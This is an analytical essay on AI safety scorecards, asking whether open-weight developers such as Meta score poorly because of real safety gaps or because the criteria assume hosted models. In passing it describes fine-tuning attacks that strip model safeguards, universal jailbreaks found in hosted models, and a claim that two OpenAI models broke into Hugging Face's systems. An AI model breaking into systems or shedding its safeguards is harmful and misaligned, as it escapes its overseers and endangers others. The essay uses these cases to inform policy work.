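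In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta ranked sixth with a score of 1.10. It rose to fourth partly because its score improved and partly because xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.AI's from 1.12 to 0.88. Among developers that publish weights, DeepSeek's score fell the most, from 1.02 to 0.47. The lower scores don't prove that the companies became less careful, because between editions the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

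### Why Meta's position changes

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead, as did Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project counted. They gave credit only for explicit commitments in a Framework, while the others also considered model cards and safety research, of which Google DeepMind publishes a great deal.

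That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the Institute's reviewers also disagreed with SaferAI about the Frameworks themselves. The Institute assesses Frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel decides the grades. In the 2025 edition, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its Framework and Meta a D+. These were probably the same versions that SaferAI scored at 20% and 21%, so most of that disagreement must come from how the assessors judged and weighted what they read.

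By the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed, with Google DeepMind graded C and Meta C-. Meta had published version 2 of its framework in the meantime. The reviewers praised version 2's threat modelling but called the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. One reviewer wrote that Meta leaves its "thresholds undisclosed", which seems to conflict with the figures the framework gives for both hacking and biology tests. The reviewer may have meant that Meta has not published a figure for every decision.

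The one-point gap between the two companies in SaferAI's ratings is also too small to mean much. The part on finding new risks after release counts for only 1.25% of the total, but Meta's lead of about 53 percentage points there adds roughly 0.7 of a point to its overall score. If the assessors had given less credit for Meta's workshops, the two companies would have scored almost the same.

SaferAI's written summary of Meta does not always match its table either. The summary praises Meta for defining risk thresholds more clearly in numbers than other companies, but Meta scored 0% on that criterion. It also places Meta in the bottom three for governance, although the table puts three companies below it. These mismatches may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. They are another reason not to rely on small differences in scores, but they don't discredit the study, and readers can find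 them only because SaferAI published so much detail.

Comparisons over time need similar care. Semafor reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's first round in October 2024. Meta had no Framework then and published its first in February 2025, so some improvement was likely. SaferAI had also narrowed the material it considered from all public documents, including research papers, to Frameworks alone. That change probably helped Meta and hurt Google DeepMind, regardless of what either company did about safety between rounds.

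### What scores based on documents can establish

Scoring is good at showing whether a company has made a commitment, how specific it is and whether the company later weakened it. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's policy listed the evidence the company would use to check its safeguards after release, including attempts at misuse and further testing. The next version replaced the list with the words "post-market monitoring". SaferAI lowered the company's score, and anyone can see why by comparing the two texts. Companies sometimes have good reasons for such changes, but outsiders can't judge reasons that a company doesn't give.

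Scores are much weaker evidence of what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its Framework to share test results. They also checked only whether a Framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A developer could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one.

A company can therefore improve its score just by writing more. If Meta copied NVIDIA's promise of regular safety drills and got the same 75% for incidents, its overall score would rise by about one point, even if it never held a drill. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller than that.

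The public Framework may not be the document that matters for compliance. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but SaferAI scored the company's older policy because it was more comprehensive. An outside assessor who finds no monitoring plan for an open-weight model can reasonably ask the developer for one, but can't conclude that the AI Office hasn't received one.

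Independent audits could show whether companies keep their promises. G42 commits to an outside audit every year. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic commits to one roughly every year, covering procedures but not results. Meta scored 10% on independent audits and NVIDIA 0%. For an open-weight developer, such an audit could cover its records of monitoring and incidents.

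## Whether low scores show a safety gap or an unsuitable yardstick

Developers known for publishing weights score below Anthropic and OpenAI in both SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's. Their scores are low partly because the assessors used a standard made for hosted models, and partly because these developers do less to control serious risks. But in SaferAI's figures for Meta, the largest shortfall is in governance, which does not depend on hosting.

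### The case against the yardstick

Many of the measures that earn credit in these studies, such as checks on customers, work only on the developer's own servers. OpenAI scored 75%, the highest of the 12 companies, for describing how well its safeguards must work. According to Stelling and colleagues, it set targets for resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to trusted users. A developer of open-weight models can train a model to resist jailbreaks, but it can't detect harmful use of downloaded copies or choose who runs them.

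Some safety benefits of open release receive no credit in the scores. All 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company that hosts its model can obstruct evaluators by closing their accounts, but Meta cannot do this to someone who has downloaded Llama 4. Meta also scored 0% for letting outsiders repeat its checks on safeguards, even though anyone with the weights could test how often Llama 4 refuses dangerous requests.

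François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for openness in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Their paper came out of the Columbia Convening, where Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that open models allow more independent scrutiny and let people in different countries and cultures adapt safeguards to their own needs. They also argue that safety depends on the whole system as much as on the model. On that view, a hospital that installs a filter around its own copy of a model makes the model's use safer, even though the developer gets no credit for the filter.

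A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also decides when to change it, so it can test a new version first and keep the old one. By contrast, OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update changed the model behind ChatGPT for everyone at once.

Hugging Face made a related argument in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft of the Code. It recommended that independent researchers do more of the work on risk, with developers supplying information and applying the results. It warned that large companies can more easily afford to build their own compliance programmes, whether or not those programmes reduce harm.

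Hugging Face criticized the third draft more sharply in *EU AI Act* (2025). It said that three of the four risks every Signatory had to assess (weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) presented open developers with "an impossible challenge". It argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to measure these risks, so small teams that depend on shared methods could not show that they had done enough. It also complained that the draft mostly adjusted requirements to the level of risk and not to the type of developer.

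Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, questions whether closing access reduces risk at all. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. For people elsewhere, open weights are one of the few ways to run a capable model without sending their data abroad. If governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects use to move to places with even less oversight. Gomes also points out that hosting does not prevent fine-tuning attacks. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break the safeguards of its hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

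### The case that the gap is real

If a safety control is missing and nothing replaces it, the risk remains whatever the reason. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware suffers the same harm whether the developer of the attackers' model could not log their prompts or chose not to. Moreover, the developer could log every prompt until it published the weights, and it gave up that ability by choosing to publish them.

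On this view, a developer that plans to publish weights should face stricter tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before an open release matters more because the release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend lower danger thresholds for open release. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release models more openly only as far as they have shown that this is safe, regardless of precedent or ideology.

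The remaining risk matters more as open-weight models improve. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Defenders therefore had about four months after the hosted model's release before anyone could download and modify a model with similar skills at these tasks.

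Hosted models have serious flaws too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many kinds of dangerous request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch those models for every user, and OpenAI could screen the data that customers upload to its fine-tuning service, or close the service. The GPT-3.5 experiment therefore shows that a host can fail to use the controls it has.

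Outside scrutiny can't fully make up for this, because most of it comes after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Scrutiny helps more when evaluators get access before release, but developers of hosted models can offer that access too.

The sources that favour openness are also limited in how they cover the Code's risks. François and colleagues concentrated on accidents and misuse by people with little skill, and largely set aside attacks by experienced, determined adversaries. Several of them worked for companies with an interest in open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Their argument is strong for a company that wants to deploy a model responsibly, but it does not show how to stop someone who wants to do harm.

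Hugging Face's objection was mainly about the size of developers and the state of the science, and only partly about hosting. A small company that hosts its model would have the same trouble measuring manipulation, while Meta can afford the research. Hugging Face's scepticism about the risks is also less convincing now that two OpenAI models have broken into its systems. It had described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

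Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees using forbidden chatbots, so it applies only indirectly to model weights. Gomes also accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where someone can audit it. Gomes prefers built-in chip controls that could record training runs or limit unapproved ones. These might one day work for open-weight models, but no developer can introduce them alone, and older chips would lack them.

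### Tests made for open release

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, take a middle position. They agree that existing evaluation practices suit hosted models and overlook risks specific to published weights, but they want developers to test in proportion to those risks, not to test less. Evaluations designed for hosted models can even be too lenient on open-weight models if they test only the unmodified version.

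They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all the approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none. This is better evidence of a gap than the SaferAI ranking, because the standard was made for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this review, similarly found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

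Paskov and colleagues judged the models by their own standard, which they published after all 37 model families had come out, so a developer that fell short had not ignored a known rule. Their review also covers only evaluation, so a developer could pass it and still have no plan for monitoring or incidents.

At least one developer now does much of what the safety commitments require. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind the Swiss model Apertus, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, tests each release candidate. The team makes a version with the refusals removed, so that it can test capabilities the refusals would otherwise hide, and gives outside evaluators early access to that version. It also examines each candidate by hand, and a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release. The team can do all of this without hosting the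 model for users.

### Four questions for any criterion

An assessor can separate the two explanations by asking four questions about each criterion on which an open-weight developer scores badly:

1. Does the criterion ask for an outcome, or for a particular tool?
2. If it asks for a tool, does an open-weight developer have another way to reach the same outcome?
3. Has the developer committed to using it?
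4. If there is no other way, what risk is left?

A criterion might ask for a filter on a model's outputs so that fewer people get dangerous answers. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Companies that host a model for customers can install Shieldstral, which partly achieves that goal, but the risk from attackers who run their own copies of the model remains.

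EU law has a similar test in the principle of proportionality, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies to evaluations of AI models. As the European Commission summarises it, an evaluation must be informative enough about a specific risk, no comparably informative evaluation can be less burdensome, and the information must be worth the burden. A substitute therefore has to work about as well as the method it replaces. An open-weight developer could not replace careful testing with a short questionnaire merely because the questionnaire is cheaper.

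Input logging helps developers discover misuse early enough to act. An open-weight developer can partly replace it by logging its own hosted service, asking other hosts to share what they see, following public derivatives and taking reports from the public. A developer that has committed to none of these measures deserves a low score, because each was available. If it has committed to all of them, it should not lose further marks for failing to log copies on other people's computers. The assessor should still record that the developer will probably not see misuse by someone who runs a private copy and says nothing about it.

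**Incident channels** don't depend on the developer hosting the model. Their purpose is to let a victim, a security company or a police force reach someone at the developer who will act on the report. An email address and a rule on who answers it would be a start. NVIDIA, which publishes weights, scored highest of all 12 companies on incident procedures, so a low score here shows a safety gap.

Fine-tuning tests don't depend on hosting either, and publishing the weights makes them more necessary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation requirement, which gives fine-tuning as an example, with the practices of eight companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI. A developer that lacks the staff could pay an outside team. On some criteria, SaferAI already gives full marks to a company that has others do robust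 evaluations instead of doing them itself. The yardstick doesn't excuse the 0% that NVIDIA and Cohere scored on whether they test a model as hard as a likely attacker would.

Internal audit checks whether a company keeps its promises. Any company can set one up, and a thorough external audit could serve much the same purpose. Meta scored 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit, so it had not committed to a thorough external audit either. But OpenAI and Amazon also scored 0% for internal audit, and the best score, Microsoft's, was only 50%. The gap is real, but it is common across the industry and is little evidence of a problem particular to open-weight developers.

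### Recalculating Meta's score

SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria equally, so it is easy to calculate how much a fairer score in one group would raise the total. The criteria that depend most on hosting are in the risk treatment group. The table replaces some of Meta's scores with more generous ones. The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best commitment among the 12 companies on every criterion in a group.

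| Scenario | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta as scored | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21.25% |
| Meta with Anthropic's treatment score | 23% | 27% | 41% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Meta with the peer ceiling for treatment | 23% | 27% | 54% | 15% | 29.75% |
| Meta with the peer ceilings for analysis and treatment | 23% | 39% | 54% | 15% | 32.75% |
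| Meta with Anthropic's governance score | 23% | 27% | 20% | 49% | 29.75% |
| Anthropic as scored | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34.25% |

Even if Meta matched its highest-scoring peer on treatment, it would score about 30% overall and remain behind Anthropic. It would need 72% on treatment to match Anthropic's total, far more than any company achieved. Matching Anthropic on governance would raise Meta's total by as much as matching the top peer on treatment, and Meta could do that without hosting any models.

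Leaving out the treatment group makes little difference. Meta's average over the other three groups is about 22%, and it stays fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42. Its gap with Anthropic shrinks from 13 points to about 10.

Meta's scores support the same conclusion, since it is one point below the median on treatment and five points below on governance. If hosting were the main reason for its low scores, it should be further below the median on treatment than on governance. Publishing weights does not prevent a company from scoring better on governance either. NVIDIA, which publishes weights, got 23%, almost twice Google DeepMind's 12%.

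These calculations rest on one study of what companies wrote, and Meta has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. The groups are also too broad to isolate the effect of hosting. The treatment group includes fine-tuning tests, which any developer can run, and protection against theft, which matters much less once the weights are public. Amazon scored 74% on protection against theft with nearly three pages on matters such as encryption, while Meta scored 10%. Some measures that depend on hosting, including OpenAI's targets for detecting misuse and restricting access, are in the analysis group instead, so the table also has a row that raises both groups' scores.

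The study also covers few developers of open-weight models, mainly Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere. If they scored at the peer ceiling for treatment, NVIDIA would rise from 16% to about 26% and Cohere from 8% to about 18%, and both would still trail Anthropic and OpenAI. So hosting can't explain most of the gap between these three companies and the leaders, but the figures are too coarse to show exactly how much it explains.

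### How a fairer gap analysis would work

The choice of yardstick matters in practice for Meta, which has not signed the Code. Meta may have to show compliance through a gap analysis, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. It would then have to decide how the gap analysis should treat measures it can't apply to downloaded copies of its models.

Marking criteria that require hosting "not applicable" would be misleading. Suppose a developer scores 50% on eight criteria and 0% on two that require hosting, for an average of 40%. If the assessor drops those two, the average rises to 50%, although the model is no safer. But if the zeros stay in, a reader can't tell from the average whether the developer neglected something it could have done.

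A better analysis would give the developer 50% for the eight criteria that apply to everyone and report the other two separately. For each of those two, it would state what the tool is meant to achieve, what the developer does instead, how well that works and what risk remains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models for safety, similarly recommends reporting the kind of access people have to a model separately from how well the model withstands attacks and how well its developer documents it. It also says that anyone comparing open and closed models should acknowledge that outsiders can observe more of one than of the other.

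Applied to Meta, using version 2 of its policy where possible, the entries might look like this:

| Criterion | Depends on hosting? | What Meta has committed to | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input logging | Yes, for downloaded copies | Watching for misuse "across our products", with no specific method for other copies | Misuse of private copies goes unseen, and Meta may also miss public derivatives |
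| Incident channels | No | Using internal and external sources and reporting critical incidents "as appropriate" | Reports may reach the authorities late or not at all |
| Fine-tuning tests | No | Fine-tuning the model in dangerous fields before an open release | Attackers may have better data or newer methods |
| Internal audit | No | Nothing in the earlier policy that SaferAI scored | Broken commitments may go unnoticed |

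Only input logging belongs in the separate list, and even there Meta could do more by promising to search public repositories and to ask the companies that host Muse Spark Open for information about misuse. This would improve its entry under commitments, but misuse of private copies would still be listed under remaining risk.

Assessors could score the benefits of openness separately, provided they gave credit for what people had done with the weights. A developer might list the outside teams that tested a model before release, the flaws they found and the changes the developer made. Publishing the weights should earn little credit by itself, because it does not guarantee that anyone has examined the model carefully.

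When deciding whether to publish, the developer would then have to consider the remaining risks, because Measure 4.2 requires a Signatory to find the overall risk acceptable, including any part that it cannot monitor. Unmonitored misuse may matter little for a weak model, but if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the inability to monitor misuse could be reason enough to keep the weights private, however well the developer scored on everything else.
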